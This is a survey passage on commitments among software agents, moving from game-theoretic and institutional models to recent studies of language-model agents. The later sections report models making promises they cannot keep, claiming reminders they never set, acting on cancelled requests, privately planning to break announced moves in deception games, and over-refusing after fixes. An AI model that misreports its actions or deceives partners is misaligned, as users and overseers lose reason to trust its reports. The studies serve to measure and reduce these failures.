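All these schemes except the plain optional game depend on someone to collect compensation, impose fines or pay rewards. In *Words are not Wind*, Krellner and Han (2025) asked whether promises could work without this, as they often do when friends arrange to meet for coffee. In their model, two agents form a joint commitment only if both are willing. (Singh would not require mutual willingness for every promise, though Alessia's nested offer to Bob has a similar effect.) Each agent pays a cost c_a and then decides whether to cooperate, which costs 1 and gives the other a benefit b.

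The most successful strategy commits only with agents it considers good, and cooperates only after a joint commitment. Everyone watches what happens and privately judges each committed agent as good if it cooperated or bad if it defected. If there was no commitment, nobody judges either agent.

Reputation has to do the work of compensation here. A fake committer saves 1 by not cooperating, but other agents then refuse to commit with it, so it loses later chances to gain b. Under most of the conditions that Krellner and Han tested, cooperation was common wherever

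b − 1 > c_a

which means that two agents who keep their promises both come out ahead. In their standard case, agents cooperated more than 70% of the time across almost all of this range, even though the simulations began with a population in which nobody committed or cooperated.

The rule about whom to judge solves a problem in earlier models of reputation. In one of these, observers disapproved of every defection, so an agent that defected against a known cheat damaged its own reputation. In another, observers excused such defections, but only if they also thought the partner was a cheat, and observers with private opinions often disagree. In Krellner and Han's model, an agent can decline to commit without changing its reputation.

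This requires everyone to know, without error, which agents have committed to each other, though observers may still misjudge whether an agent kept its commitment. Private messages between a merchant and a customer would not meet this condition. A marketplace that published its contracts might, as would the shared record in JaCaMo+.

Cooperation also fell somewhat when b was very large compared with c_a. Because observers make mistakes, agents using the successful strategy distrust some honest partners, and they lose more from each missed trade when b is large. More trusting agents then do better and spread, which allows fake committers to return and exploit them.

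The model also puts fake committers at a disadvantage. It calculates payoffs from the reputation each strategy would have in the long run, so an agent that has just started to cheat already has a bad reputation. Krellner and Han checked these reputations in separate simulations and found them mostly accurate. But in an open system, a cheat might leave and rejoin under a new name, which the model does not allow.

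### Agents that copy success

An agent in these models needs to know how much another agent earns and what strategy it follows. Merchants' programs keep both private, although their owners may notice which competitors are thriving. An agent also does not decide whether to keep a particular promise, but follows its strategy until it copies another agent's. In *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, Han (2022) points out that intentions in Bratman's sense can change or be abandoned before the next interaction, whereas agents in his group's models of intention recognition can change strategy only at the end of a generation.

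People also differ in how much they like to cooperate, regardless of what they gain from it. *Commitment & cooperation in social dilemmas with diverse individual preferences* (2025) simulates these differences. Commitments had a weaker effect in this simulation, but they still kept people inclined to cooperate from becoming uncooperative. They again worked best when they took little to set up and penalties were large, though the simulated communities took a long time to stabilize.

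The promises in these models are much simpler than Singh's commitments. An agent promises to cooperate in a single kind of game, and everyone agrees on what cooperating means. Agents cannot delegate a promise or transfer a claim to someone else, and a payment and a cancellation never cross in transit. A designer could use the models to estimate how large a penalty should be, but would still need something like Cupid's queries to establish who owes it.

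## Coordination, fair agreements and self-organising systems, 2012–2025

Agents may agree to work together and still disagree about who does what. In a prisoner's dilemma between two traders, the only good joint outcome is for both to send their goods, so a proposer only has to ask the other to cooperate. Two firms choosing between two technologies, however, may do best by choosing different ones. This gives them two good outcomes, and each firm prefers the one in which it gets the better technology. Ogbo and colleagues argue that this makes coordination harder to achieve than cooperation. A deal has to settle which firm gets the better technology and what the other firm gets in return.

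### Two firms and two technologies

In their model, each firm adopts either a high-benefit technology H, with benefit b_H and cost c_H, or a low-benefit technology L, with benefit b_L and cost c_L. If both choose the same technology, they compete, and each keeps only a fraction α of the benefit. The table shows what a firm earns.

| | The other firm chooses H | The other firm chooses L |
|---|---|---|
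| The firm chooses H | a = αb_H − c_H | b = b_H − c_H |
| The firm chooses L | c = b_L − c_L | d = αb_L − c_L |

Suppose H brings in 6, L brings in 3 and each costs 1, so b is 5 and c is 2. If competition cuts the benefit to 60%, two firms that both choose H earn 2.6 each, or 5.2 in total. They would earn 7 in total if one chose H and the other L. But neither firm will volunteer for L, because it would earn only 2.

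If competition cuts the benefit to 40%, sharing H is worth only 1.4 to each firm, so a firm would take L if it knew the other had taken H. Each would still rather have H to itself, and if both insist on H, both get 1.4.

### The fair payment

A payment from one firm to the other can solve this. As in the earlier models, a firm that proposes a deal pays ε to arrange it. If the proposer takes H, it also pays the other firm θ for taking L. Ogbo and colleagues call the deal fair if both firms end up with the same amount:

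b − ε − θ = c + θ

Solving this gives θ = (b − c − ε)/2, and each firm gets (b + c − ε)/2. With b = 5, c = 2 and ε = 1, the payment is 1 and each firm gets 3, more than the 2.6 it would get if each chose H with 60% probability. If the proposer takes L instead, it receives a payment of (b − c + ε)/2, or 2, and both firms again get 3.

For proposers to do well against every other strategy, this fair share has to be larger than what each firm would earn if both made the same choice:

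(b + c − ε)/2 > a and (b + c − ε)/2 > d

In the example, a deal can therefore cost up to 1.8 to arrange. Anyone who breaks it must also pay compensation, but any amount above 0.3 is enough here. Fake committers have little to gain in this model because they cheat by adopting the wrong technology. A fake committer that adopts H when it should have adopted L has to share H and loses the payment.

The model's fake committers never take H as agreed and then refuse to pay, although a firm would gain far more by doing so (5 instead of 3).

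### When deals raise welfare

Ogbo and colleagues simulated 100 firms that copy one another's strategies, with fair payments throughout. In one version, with b = 5 and c = 1, their formula predicts that proposers will do well as long as α is below 0.658 when a deal costs 0.1, 0.583 when it costs 1, and 0.5 when it costs 2. The simulations matched these thresholds closely. Below them, deals raised the average payoff, and raised it more when competition was fiercer.

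Above the thresholds, deals made little difference or lowered the average. At α = 0.7, for example, two firms that both choose H earn 3.2 each, but would average only 3 if they chose differently from each other, even if the deal cost nothing. The harm was greatest when firms were slow to copy success, presumably because some kept paying for deals that were not worth having.

In a larger group, the market may have room for several firms with the better technology. Ogbo and colleagues write μ for the number of firms, out of N, that can adopt H before they start to reduce one another's benefit. If k firms adopt H and k is greater than μ, each keeps only αμ/k of the benefit, and a similar rule applies to L. When exactly μ firms adopt H, the average payoff is

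A = (μb + (N − μ)c)/N

In an example with five firms, H has room for two, b = 5, c = 1 and α = 0.5. If all five adopt H, each keeps a fifth of the benefit of 6 and earns 0.2 after costs. If two adopt H and three adopt L, they earn an average of 2.6. To make this fair, each firm with H gives up 2.4 and each firm with L receives 1.6.

Proposers do better than firms that refuse all deals as long as a deal costs less than 12 to arrange. As in the prisoner's dilemma, the cost must be even lower, here below about 1.05, for proposers to do better than firms that accept deals but never propose any.

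In the simulations, proposers were most common when μ was in the middle of its range and the group therefore needed a mixture of technologies. When all five firms could adopt H without loss, they had nothing to coordinate and proposers did badly. Deals raised the average payoff whenever μ was below five. However, a single refusal cancels a group's deal, after which the proposers all adopt H. The group version also leaves out firms that break their promises.

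### What "fair" leaves out

Ogbo and colleagues judge fairness only by the two firms' final payoffs, not by what each could have earned without a deal. In the two-firm example, both would have earned 2.6 without one, so equal payoffs also mean equal gains. But if one firm could adopt H at a cost of 0.1 instead of 1, it would earn 3.5 by competing and 3.45 under the "fair" deal, so it should refuse. With a payment of 1 instead of 1.45, it would earn 3.9 and its rival 3, and both would be better off than without a deal.

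The firms in the model can't reach such a payment by bargaining, because those that accept deals accept any terms. Ogbo and colleagues tried other payments in their simulations. Average payoffs were highest when proposers kept more for themselves in highly competitive markets and gave more away in less competitive ones.

Calculating the fair payment also requires knowing b and c, which firms usually keep private. If the firm taking H reported 4 instead of its true net benefit of 5, it would pay 0.5 instead of 1 and keep 4.5 instead of 4.

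The models also leave out customers. "Social welfare" here means the average payoff of the firms, and a deal raises it by paying a rival to stay out of part of the market. Customers might face higher prices as a result, and competition authorities disapprove of such agreements. The model is better suited to agents that would otherwise duplicate each other's work than to firms whose competition benefits others.

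### Paying firms to keep a deal

A later model by Ogbo, Song and Han (2025), in *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives*, includes the cheat who takes the better technology and keeps the money. A third party arranges the deals, and each firm that joins pays half the cost. The researchers studied two games, one with b = 5 and the other with b = 2, and c = 1 in both. The table shows what firms earn before any rewards or punishments when α is 0.5 and a deal costs 1.

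| | b = 5, c = 1 | b = 2, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm, if both keep the deal | 2.5 | 1 |
| A firm that takes H and withholds the payment | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| The partner it cheats | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Each firm, if both cheat by taking H | 1.5 | 0 |

As in Han's earlier model of cooperation, an institution splits its budget between getting firms to join and either rewarding compliance or punishing breach. When b is 5, a firm gains 2 by cheating, so a budget of 1 per firm can't remove the temptation. When b is 2, a firm gains only 0.5 by cheating, and two cheats who meet earn nothing, so even a small reward can make compliance the better choice.

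This probably explains much of what happened in the simulations. With a budget of 1, coordination stayed low when b was 5, no matter how the institution divided the money. When b was 2, rewards kept coordination near its maximum unless the institution spent more than 90% of the budget on getting firms to join. Punishment worked best when about 60% went to getting firms to join.

Ogbo and colleagues conclude that reward consistently produces more coordination than punishment. This was true when the whole budget went on compliance, but their other results are more mixed. When b was 5, punishment usually did slightly better across different budgets and ways of dividing them, by up to 7.5 percentage points. When b was 2, reward did better by up to 31 points, though punishment did better by 11 points at one setting.

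The institution can also reward the wrong firms, because it sees only their choices. If a firm always adopts L, whatever it has agreed, and its partner adapts by taking H, the first firm appears to have kept its promise and the institution pays both.

Ogbo and colleagues cite two practical examples in support: a British government review of technology adoption, and subsidised cutting machinery in a cluster of Pakistani manufacturers. Both are about getting more firms to adopt the same technology, whereas firms in the model do best by adopting different ones. The examples therefore support the use of incentives in general more than they support this model.

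### Vehicles without a central controller

In a self-organising system, order arises from the agents' local decisions, without a central controller. Commitments appeal to designers of such systems because they let an agent rely on another without controlling it or knowing how it works. In their earlier paper, Ogbo and colleagues wrote that Singh, Chopra and Winikoff's research did "not consider the dynamical aspects of the systems" or address when the benefits of commitments justify their costs. The criticism is fair if "dynamical" refers to populations whose strategies change. Ogbo and colleagues also said their results could inform the design of self-organising systems, but they did not build one.

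Engineers in Belgium had already built a decentralised system that used a kind of commitment. Egemin makes automatic guided vehicles, driverless trucks that carry loads around factories and warehouses. Its central server used to plan every journey, which was reliable and made errors easy to diagnose. But customers wanted vehicles that could switch to a better job on the way, or leave for maintenance and come back, without anyone intervening.

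Between 2004 and 2007, Egemin and researchers at the Katholieke Universiteit Leuven developed an alternative to the server, in which agents made the decisions. Weyns, Holvoet and colleagues (2008) report in *Decentralized Control of Automatic Guided Vehicles* that the team wrote about 100,000 lines of code. They ran the system on real vehicles and tested it in larger simulations of the kind used in industry.

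Each vehicle has its own agent, and each load that needs moving has a transport agent on a computer in the warehouse. They can agree on jobs through a protocol called DynCNET:

1. The transport agent asks nearby vehicles for proposals.
2. The vehicles reply.
3. The transport agent provisionally accepts the best proposal.
4. The vehicle tells the transport agent when it has started the job, and is then bound to do it.

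Between steps 3 and 4, the vehicle may switch to a better job, or the transport agent may switch to a better vehicle.

In *An Architectural Style for Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, Weyns and Oquendo (2019) describe a vehicle that makes a "situated commitment" when it accepts a job. The commitment has a name, a context, an activation condition and an effect on the agent's choices. The one called "Work" applies to a parked vehicle that has accepted a job. Every second, the vehicle's agent scores its possible actions and picks the highest-scoring one. In one example, parking starts with a score of 2 and working with 1. The commitment adds the parking score to the working score, raising it to 3. This score and signals such as a nearby load contribute to the scores of particular actions, and the vehicle picks up the load.

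*Architectural Design of a Situated Multiagent System for Controlling Automatic Guided Vehicles* (Weyns and Holvoet, 2007) defines a situated commitment as an engagement to prefer the actions of a particular role. This is closer to an intention that two agents have agreed on than to a social commitment in Singh's sense. A vehicle can even have a situated commitment to charge its own battery, which it owes to nobody.

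Weyns and Holvoet compared DynCNET with the standard contract net protocol, which doesn't let agents switch assignments. DynCNET performed better on every measure but needed twice the bandwidth. It completed 467 transports in their tests, with an average of 414 changes of assignment.

They also tested a method without negotiation, in which vehicles respond to virtual fields that attract or repel them. This method completed 515 transports with similar bandwidth and coped better with lost messages, which could stop DynCNET from working. However, engineers had no standard methods for designing it. Explicit agreements therefore helped the vehicles, but they were not the only way to get the flexibility that customers wanted.

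To avoid collisions, a vehicle marks out the area it will cover on the next part of its route, and its software asks nearby vehicles for permission. A nearby vehicle refuses if it has already reserved an overlapping area. If two vehicles want overlapping areas and neither has a reservation, the one with the more important load goes first. The requesting vehicle moves on only when all the nearby vehicles have agreed. Otherwise, it waits a random time before asking again.

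Similar ideas guide cars in a routing system that has run only in simulation, on a map of the Belgian city of Leuven with over 1,600 road elements. Each car's agent books time on the roads ahead with the agents that monitor them, which use the bookings to forecast traffic. The car's agent regularly checks for better routes and renews or changes its booking.

Weyns and Oquendo restrict their approach to systems with a single owner. They use "openness" to mean that vehicles can come and go, not that different parties build them. A vehicle needs no compensation for giving up a job to a better-placed one, because the same owner benefits. If two haulage companies owned the vehicles, they would need something like Ogbo and colleagues' payments and somebody to enforce them.

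### Institutions that run themselves

The political economist Elinor Ostrom found communities in places including Spain, Switzerland and Japan that had managed shared resources such as water by making and enforcing their own rules, rather than relying on an outside authority. She identified eight principles that the lasting ones had in common. In *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis wrote six of these principles as rules for software agents. They used the event calculus, as Yolum and Singh had done for commitments.

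Pitt and colleagues then simulated 100 members and 20 outsiders drawing on a shared pool that refills at varying rates. One member serves as head, one as gatekeeper and one as monitor.

| Ostrom's principle | How it works in the simulation |
|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries | Only members may draw on the pool |
| 2. Rules that suit local conditions | Members make requests, and the head allocates shares by queue or by ration |
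| 3. Members help to choose the rules | Members vote for a queue or rations, depending on how full the pool is |
| 4. Monitoring | The monitor checks some of the members and reports those who take too much |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | Offenders lose access for 5 rounds, then 10, then 15, and after that their membership |
| 6. Cheap ways to settle disputes | Members may appeal, and the head lifts the sanction if they have had no reports in the previous 30 rounds |

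Pitt and colleagues used obligations and powers instead of Singh's commitments, though Singh might describe the monitor's duty to report as a commitment to the group. Their work fills a gap in Singh's model, which relies on a context to judge disputes and penalise offenders but does not specify how. Their agents can do both themselves and change some of the rules as conditions change.

They ran each version 100 times. When all members obeyed the rules but half the outsiders stole from the pool, guarding the boundary was not enough, and every pool was empty by about round 140. With the first three principles in force, every institution survived to the end.

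Those three principles failed when half the members also took too much and some took the wrong amount by mistake, and four fifths of the pools ran dry by round 140. Monitoring saved most of them, but the institutions expelled many members for honest mistakes. Graduated sanctions kept more members and prevented every pool from running dry. Appeals kept even more members, although a few pools ran dry because some deliberate offenders escaped punishment.

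The right amount of monitoring depended on how the members behaved. The next table shows the total amount of the resource that agents took over the life of the institution, in thousands of units, when nobody made mistakes. The theoretical maximum was 2,002.

| | No monitoring of members | Monitor checks 1% | Monitor checks 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All members obey | 1,987 | 1,829 | 405 |
| Half take too much | 606 | 734 | 1,306 |

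Checking ten members uses 500 units a round, about as much as ten members would request for themselves. If everybody is honest, checking alone empties the pool, but if half the members take too much, it saves more than it uses.

Pitt and colleagues overstate their findings when they conclude that Ostrom's principles are necessary and sufficient for lasting institutions of this kind. Obedient members did well without the last three principles in the table, and heavy monitoring destroyed their institution. The simulation also left out Ostrom's principle that institutions should nest inside larger ones, and it satisfied her principle that outside authorities should not interfere only because it had no outside authorities.

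The monitor also never makes a false report, and the same agents keep the roles of head and gatekeeper throughout. A corrupt head could favour its friends, a problem that removing a central controller is supposed to avoid. Agents change their behaviour in response to sanctions without working out whether they would still gain by taking too much.

Pitt and colleagues suggest using such institutions for cloud computing and electricity grids, but they tested them only in the simulator, where the experimenters knew how many members would cheat and could set the level of monitoring to match. A working institution would have to find out how many members would cheat, and Pitt and colleagues left that problem for later research.

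## Commitments made by language-model agents, 2025–2026

The software agents described so far send messages from a fixed list. A designer specifies what each message commits its sender to, so software such as Azorus can track what each agent owes. A language-model agent uses a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to write its messages and choose its actions. It acts by calling tools, which are ordinary programs that do things like set a reminder or search a database. If the agent writes "I'll remind you tomorrow," that doesn't set a reminder, and its software doesn't have to record that it owes one.

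In the position paper *LLM-enabled Social Agents*, Gürcan and Challenger (2026) argue that a language model cannot by itself guarantee that commitments persist. They propose storing commitments outside the model and giving it the relevant ones whenever it makes a decision.

### Promises that nothing can carry out

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a reminder to pay the rent tomorrow morning, and it agrees. If the chatbot runs only when the user writes to it, it will not be running tomorrow morning. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, gave such promises their name and built their definition on Singh's:

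c = ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩

Agent x owes user y the action α once the condition φ holds, within the time window δ, unless a release ρ ends the promise. The commitment is empty if nothing in the agent's tools or running conditions could carry out α in time. A checker can decide this from a single reply and a description of the agent's setup, without waiting for tomorrow. There are three ways for a promise to be empty:

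| Type of failure | What the agent lacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A tool for the action | "I'll email you the summary" |
| Temporal | A way to run at the right moment | "I'll remind you tomorrow" |
| Agentive | A way to get somebody else to act | "A colleague will call you back" |

Tang and colleagues also count two failures that can occur when the right tool exists. An agent may promise a reminder but never call the reminder tool, which leaves the promise "unanchored", or it may report that it has set a reminder when it has not. Singh would call that report a dialectical commitment, since it claims that something is true.

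Singh would probably also say that an empty commitment is still a commitment. The chatbot owes the reminder even though it is certain to break its promise, just as the overbooked airline owes 120 seats. Tang and colleagues keep Singh's debtor, creditor and condition, but they leave out the context that would judge the violation and everything else that happens after the promise. They study one agent and its user, so they have no need to ask whether several agents share an owner.

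Their test used 293 requests: 93 for reminders or follow-ups, and 50 each for monitoring something, arranging a callback, delivering something later, and remembering something for the next conversation. Four small open models (8 to 14 billion parameters) answered them in five setups. The table shows how often the models' replies failed when the instructions did not mention what the agent could do between messages.

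| What the agent had | Replies that failed |
|---|---|
| No tools | 45.9% |
| Basic tools, such as a clock and a document search | 32.8% |
| Basic tools and a scheduler | 14.8% |
| Basic tools and a memory that lasts between conversations | 28.8% |
| Basic tools and a way to pass requests to human staff | 23.7% |

When the models had no tools, 37.2% of their replies contained an empty commitment and 8.7% claimed an action that never happened. The best of the four models failed in 35.5% of replies and the worst in 59.7%. Llama 3.1 failed in half of its replies without tools but was the most willing to use a scheduler when it had one, so its readiness to agree did harm only when it could not follow through.

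The agent's role affected what it promised. When Tang and colleagues told the models to act as customer support for a utility company, 27.3% of the promises they made without tools were about what a colleague or a team would do, compared with 1.3% for a general assistant. In making such a promise, the model tries to make someone else a debtor, which only the context can do under Singh's 1999 rules.

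GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model, failed in only 4.4% of replies without tools. It usually said it could not do what the user wanted, or explained how the user could do it. With a scheduler, it called the tool in 34.8% of replies. In another 36.5%, it usually asked a question before acting.

Tang and colleagues tried three fixes on the open models. In the first, they told the model when it would run and what it would remember. In the second, they told it to call the right tool or decline. In the third, they checked each finished reply and had the model rewrite the bad ones. A fix can cause over-refusal, in which an agent declines something it could have done. Before any fix, this happened in about 7% of replies with a scheduler. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

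| Fix | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduler | Over-refusal with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Give instructions | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Rewriting replies looks like the best fix, although it raised over-refusal by 5 points in the setup with memory. The comparison favours rewriting, because the same checker chose which replies to rewrite and then graded the results. With rewriting, the user only learns that no reminder is coming. None of the fixes reliably got the models to call a scheduler they already had.

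The checker combined fixed rules with judgments by GPT-6.1 Sol. To validate it, two people labelled 300 replies from the open models, and they agreed almost perfectly where their samples overlapped. The checker's overall label matched theirs 77% of the time. It caught 92% of the failures they found, but by their labels, 31% of the replies it marked as failures were false alarms. Even with all such false alarms removed, the failure rate was at least 31.5% when the models had no tools. However, more than half of the requests came from templates, and the lower bound was 18% on requests taken from real voice-assistant commands.

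The figure for GPT-6.1 Sol is less certain, because the model graded its own replies and the two people labelled none of them. It also ran at different settings from the open models. The gap between 4.4% and 45.9% is probably too wide for lenient self-grading to explain, but it is not an exact measure of progress.

Empty commitments were rare in ordinary use in 2023 and 2024 because few users asked a chatbot to do anything later. Tang and colleagues estimated a rate of about 0.4 per 1,000 replies in chat logs from those years.

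### Losing track of a promise, or breaking it for gain

Language-model agents that can keep a promise may still lose track of whether they should. Wei and colleagues tested Singh's release rule in workplace chats where an assistant might, for example, promise Alice to book a room once her agenda is final. Larger models tended to drop the promise when a colleague other than Alice told them to. Smaller models often made the opposite mistake and booked the room after Alice had cancelled. Qwen3.5-9B did this in 69% of runs, typically acknowledging the cancellation and then carrying out the promise anyway.

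Stating the rule that only Alice, or someone she names, can release the promise helped with interfering colleagues but barely affected the smaller models' mistake. Some of these models did worse when shown a record of whom they had promised. Gemma ignored 74% of valid cancellations with the record, up from 53% without it, presumably because the record still listed the promise as open. When the record also showed cancellations, the figure fell to 32%.

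Wei and colleagues then had the models keep the record themselves. Gemma now ignored only 4% of valid cancellations. But without a rule about who may cancel, the models also recorded invalid cancellations in 42% to 85% of the runs that included one. gpt-6-luna handled 49% of runs correctly with the rule alone and 83% with both the rule and the record. This supports Gürcan and Challenger's case for an outside store, provided the store tracks the state of each commitment and the agent knows who may change it. Wei and colleagues use Singh's debtor, creditor and release rule, with the operator's policy as the context. They again study a single agent serving people in one company.

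These are mistakes, but an agent may also break a promise because it benefits from doing so. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in simple games in which players announce a move and then choose one in private. In one game, five diners split a bill. A diner who announces the cheap dish but orders the expensive one gains 5 in enjoyment and pays only 1.2 more, as does each of the other four. Across six games, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases.

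That number is less serious than it sounds because the models had not chosen to promise anything. The researchers assigned the announcements and instructed the models to maximise their payoff.

In the repeated games of *When Agents Lie* (2026), models announced their own moves. When they broke an announcement, they had usually planned the different move in private beforehand, and did so in over 90% of cases under the conditions with the most deception. Nobody in these games can claim compensation for a broken promise, so the results show how little a bare promise restrains an agent told to win. A context that penalised violations might restrain it more.

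### Delegation without a central planner

Language-model agents that work in teams also make promises to each other. Many teams have one agent plan the work and hand it out, which brings back the weaknesses that Jennings saw in a central controller. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, replace the planner with commitments. When agent i asks agent j for something, it creates a record:

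C(i→j) = ⟨d, s, ρ⟩

Here d describes the result i wants and the terms, including when work may start, what counts as finished, and j's permissions and budget. The state of the commitment is s, and ρ lists what each agent must do in that state.

Suppose a report-writing agent needs sales figures from a database that only a second agent can search. The commitment then goes through these states:

1. Requested: the writer has asked, and the searcher owes nothing yet.
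2. Agreed: the searcher has accepted.
3. Detached: the condition for starting work holds.
4. Executing: the searcher has reported that it has started.
5. Discharged: the writer has checked the figures against the agreed criterion.

A commitment can also end as violated, cancelled, released or expired. Fixed rules exclude actions that don't fit the current state, such as starting work before accepting the request.

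The writer must also follow progress from the moment it asks until the commitment ends, and step in if something goes wrong, perhaps by asking another agent. If the searcher needs a third agent to unlock the database, it makes a new commitment with that agent and still owes the writer the figures. Each agent sees only its own commitments, but together these commitments form a plan for the whole team that no agent drew up. In the runs that Nguyen and colleagues examined, 35.2% of these plans were simple chains, 24.2% centred on a specialist and 27.5% were mixtures. In 44% of runs, agents discovered only after starting work that they needed help.

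Delegation in Singh's model makes another agent the debtor, so a second valve maker that took over Valvano's order would owe the valves to Hot Air. Under Nguyen and colleagues' scheme, Valvano would still owe them to Hot Air, and the second maker would owe them to Valvano. This is subcontracting, which Singh could describe as two ordinary commitments without using his delegate operation. Chopra and Singh's rules for crossed messages are closer to Nguyen and colleagues' scheme because the original debtor stays bound unless it cancels, but the new debtor still makes its promise directly to the creditor.

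Subcontracting protects Hot Air from having to rely on a supplier it did not choose, but if Valvano disappears, Hot Air has no claim on the second maker.

Nguyen and colleagues keep Singh's debtor, creditor and most of the life cycle, but the duties they give the creditor are closer to Jennings's joint responsibility, in which everyone looks after the shared plan. They drop the outside context, so the agent that requested the work also decides whether it is good enough. In an open system, a customer could use that power to reject good work and avoid paying. Nguyen and colleagues do not discuss who owns the agents, but the agents all work on one shared mission, so they have no such conflict of interest.

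The tests used teams of sixteen agents running either Qwen3-4B, a small open model, or OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Two of the benchmarks, Claw-Eval and Claw-Eval-Live, consist of office-style tasks that need several tools. The researchers divided the tools among the agents so that no agent could finish a task alone. They compared their method with ten others.

| Benchmark and model | Score with commitments | Best other method |
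|---|---|---|
| Claw-Eval, Qwen3-4B | 63.0 | 44.3 |
| Claw-Eval, GPT-5.4 | 72.8 | 66.5 |
| Claw-Eval-Live, Qwen3-4B | 61.4 | 59.5 |
| Claw-Eval-Live, GPT-5.4 | 79.4 | 71.9 |

The largest gain is 18.7 points, but the others range from 1.9 to 7.5. The method made less difference on problems that one agent can solve alone. With GPT-5.4, it tied for first on AIME25, a set of competition mathematics problems, and came 1.5 points behind the best method on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

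Nguyen and colleagues also scored responsibility as the average of four measures: how often agents reported failures, changed course after them and fixed them, and how much of the task they completed. Their method scored 82.8 and the best alternative 72.6. Teams with high responsibility scores also did well on the tasks, as expected when a quarter of the score is task completion. The score also rewards reporting failures, which their protocol explicitly requires.

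Removing parts of the method provides better evidence. With GPT-5.4, the Claw-Eval score fell from 72.8 to 60.4 without the requesting agent's duties, to 56.6 without the life cycle, and to 46.7 without the message protocol. The full method's lead therefore seems to depend on the commitments and not just on communication between agents.

A further test measured how well the monitoring part of the method identified which agent had caused a recorded failure, and how. It scored 35.0 with GPT-5.4, against 25.1 for OpenAI's older o3 model without the method. With Qwen3-4B it scored 24.3, slightly below o3. Because the models differ, the test cannot separate the benefit of the method from the benefit of a newer model.

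### Checking promises in Minecraft

In a simulated world, a program can check directly whether an agent has delivered. *GenCoord* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build things. In one task, agent A knows that the team must deliver a crafting table, and agent B knows which of them has to make it. A should hand over planks if B has to make the table, or the finished table if A has to make it.

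The agents do not discuss this in ordinary sentences. One sends a short coded message listing the steps it will take and the steps it wants the other to take. If the two agents' steps fit together, the program creates two commitments. When B does the crafting, they are:

- C(A, B, planks received)
- CC(B, A, planks received, table delivered)

The program then reads the agents' inventories and the contents of the chest to check whether each commitment has been met. It records the handover as an event, so A's promise still counts as kept after B turns the planks into a table. This follows Singh's principle that whether a debtor has kept a commitment depends on the facts. Zhu and colleagues are closer to Castelfranchi on acceptance, though, because no commitment exists until both agents' plans agree.

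Checking commitments separately from tasks was useful. In one experiment, the researchers deliberately gave agents the wrong feedback about who should do the crafting. The agents fulfilled all 403 commitments they made but succeeded in none of the 480 trials, because the wrong agent had made the table. With correct feedback, they succeeded in 419 of 480. A record of fulfilled commitments is therefore little evidence that the agents made the right ones.

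The coded messages also saved time. Small models running on a local computer succeeded in all 128 test tasks with either coded messages or free conversation, but the median time to reach a commitment was 2.3 seconds with the code and 7.1 seconds with conversation. Putting the same information into JSON, a common but wordier data format, took almost as long as conversation. The coded messages were therefore faster because they were shorter, and a fixed format alone helped little.

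On unfamiliar kinds of task, agents succeeded 98.1% of the time when they committed to several steps at once and 91.3% of the time when they decided one step at a time. But the environment in these tests did not change while the agents worked, and every message arrived. Long commitments might do worse if a plan had to change halfway through.

GenCoord uses Singh's conditional commitments and cites Azorus as a forerunner, but it has no penalties and no context to settle disputes. Its two agents have private information and a common task, like members of a team with one owner. Unlike a hotel and a bank, they also share a game world whose contents a neutral program can read.

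### Agents that answer to different people

In *The Civilization Framework*, Liu (2026) designs from the start for agents that have separate owners. In Liu's example, two engineers each have an AI assistant and waste time copying messages between the two assistants. Liu would let the assistants deal with each other directly but attach every commitment to the person the assistant works for. Each person has a permanent record of commitments, which any of that person's agents can read and act on. If an agent shuts down halfway through a job, its successor can take over the commitment from the record.

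Liu uses signatures to keep the two people's records in agreement. An agent can send routine information, such as a software version, with only its own signature, but a change in a commitment's state, such as a new deadline or a claim that the work is finished, also needs the other side's signature. If the two sides disagree, the question goes to the people themselves.

Liu's design keeps more of Singh's theory than the others do, including public commitments between autonomous parties. But it again requires the creditor's approval, a rule Chopra and Singh had rejected to protect the debtor's autonomy. Liu accepts this limit on autonomy to get two matching records, and relies on the owners to resolve a deadlock. That may suit two engineers who can phone each other, but it would be slow for a marketplace with thousands of sales a minute.

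A second signature is also worth little if the agent giving it accepts claims without checking them. Liu tested this with one model, Claude Opus 5, by giving it false claims from another agent. The model adopted them in 4.2% of trials when it had full tools for checking and in 54.2% when it had only a limited search. With the limited search, the rate fell to 31.6% if the model recorded its own answer before seeing the claim, though differences in prompt wording may explain part of the drop. Liu's protocol therefore has an agent record its own judgment before it reads the other side's conclusion.

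Liu has a working version of the part that coordinates one person's agents. The experiment concerned false claims, so it remains untested whether two people's agents would keep their promises to each other under this design.
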